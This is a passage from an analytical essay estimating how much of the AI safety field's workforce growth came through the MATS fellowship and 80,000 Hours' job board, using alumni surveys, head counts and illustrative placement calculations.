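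Training programmes have more information about individual newcomers than anyone who counts staff from outside. One of the largest, MATS, pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows in four years, about 80% of whom now work directly in AI safety or security. That would be roughly 360 people, a third of McAleese's total for the whole field.

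However, many of the 360 may not be in that total. In a 2024 survey reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49% of the alumni who replied were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. McAleese's list has hardly any independent researchers. If 29% of all 446 fellows worked that way, the list would be missing well over 100 people from this programme alone.

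*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* gives more detail on a small group of fellows who stayed for extra months of research. Within five months of leaving, 61% worked full time on AI safety and 22% did some safety-related work. Only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations, while 33% did independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found employment. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned this and succeeded.

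The 61% and the 80% can both be right, since people who left MATS longer ago have had more time to find work, and the 80% isn't limited to full-time work. But the 80% comes from a recruitment post, where MATS has an interest in reporting a high number.

In a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni told MATS where they worked. The written summary puts 50–80% or more of them at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying table gives 83–100%, depending on the cohort. The table also puts between half and all of each cohort at leading AI companies, which is hard to believe given the 2024 group's outcomes. The survey supports little beyond the general point that most alumni who reply have stayed in the field.

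Respondents most often valued the programme for improving their research or technical skills (32 people) and strengthening their CVs (30). These benefits mainly help people who already want to work in AI safety, so whatever first interested the fellows in the field, whether 80,000 Hours, a university group or the news, probably came earlier.

It also matters whether newcomers to AI safety were previously working on something else. An effective altruist who leaves a malaria charity for an AI policy institute takes a worker away from global health, unlike a student who discovers effective altruism and AI safety in the same year.

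The MATS figures suggest that most fellows did not leave established careers in other causes. In the 2024 survey, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of fellows, a master's for another 40%, and a PhD for only 20%, so many were probably still at the start of their careers. Some may have planned to work on global health or animal welfare before they chose AI, but charities would not have lost staff as a result. Policy and operations jobs may draw more experienced people, but the MATS figures provide little information about those jobs.

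CVs would be better evidence than head counts because they show where people worked before AI safety. *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic AI risks* asks for a CV or LinkedIn profile, and the census moved to the 80,000 Hours website in 2026. An analyst with access to these records could count how many people now in AI safety once worked at, for example, an animal charity. However, the records would cover only people who had chosen to share their details with employers.

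Many more people want to enter the field than there are places for them. MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers. This one programme had twice as many applicants as there are people in McAleese's count, so counting applicants would suggest a much larger pool of AI safety talent than counting staff.

### A rough bound for the job board

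The head count allows a rough estimate of how much of the field's growth could have come through 80,000 Hours' job board. The following calculation is only illustrative because it combines figures that different people collected for different purposes.

Suppose AI's share of the board's placements in 2024 was 23%, the same as its share of listings. With 142 known placements, and up to three times as many in reality, the number in AI was between

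0.23 × 142 ≈ 33 and 0.23 × 426 ≈ 98.

McAleese's growth rates imply that the field gained about 105 technical and 115 non-technical workers in the year to September 2025, or 220 in total. The founding dates in the tables give a lower figure, an average of about 140 a year since 2022. The board's placements would then be equal to the following shares of the field's yearly growth:

| Yearly growth of the field | 33 placements | 98 placements |
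|---|---|---|
| 140 people | 24% | 70% |
| 220 people | 15% | 45% |

The result depends most on the 23% assumption. If the share of placements in AI instead matched the 88% of users who click mainly on AI-related roles, 125 to 375 placements would be in AI. The upper figure is more than the whole field's growth on either estimate, so either at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong or many of the placements were in jobs that McAleese does not count.

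The definition of the field matters nearly as much. If the field has 3,000 people, in line with Qureshi's "few thousand", and grew by 25% in the past year, it gained 600 people. The 33 to 98 placements would equal only 6–16% of that growth.

Growth also doesn't count people who replace those who leave. If a tenth of the roughly 880 people in the field in September 2024 left over the next year, about 310 had to join for it to grow by 220, and 98 placements would be 32% of the newcomers instead of 45%. Some placements will have gone to people already in the field, which would lower the share further. Since most people who apply through the board are probably not effective altruists, the number of effective altruists among the 33 to 98 could be small.

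80,000 Hours already knows which organisations the 142 people joined, so it could remove the largest uncertainty by publishing how many of them went to work on AI.
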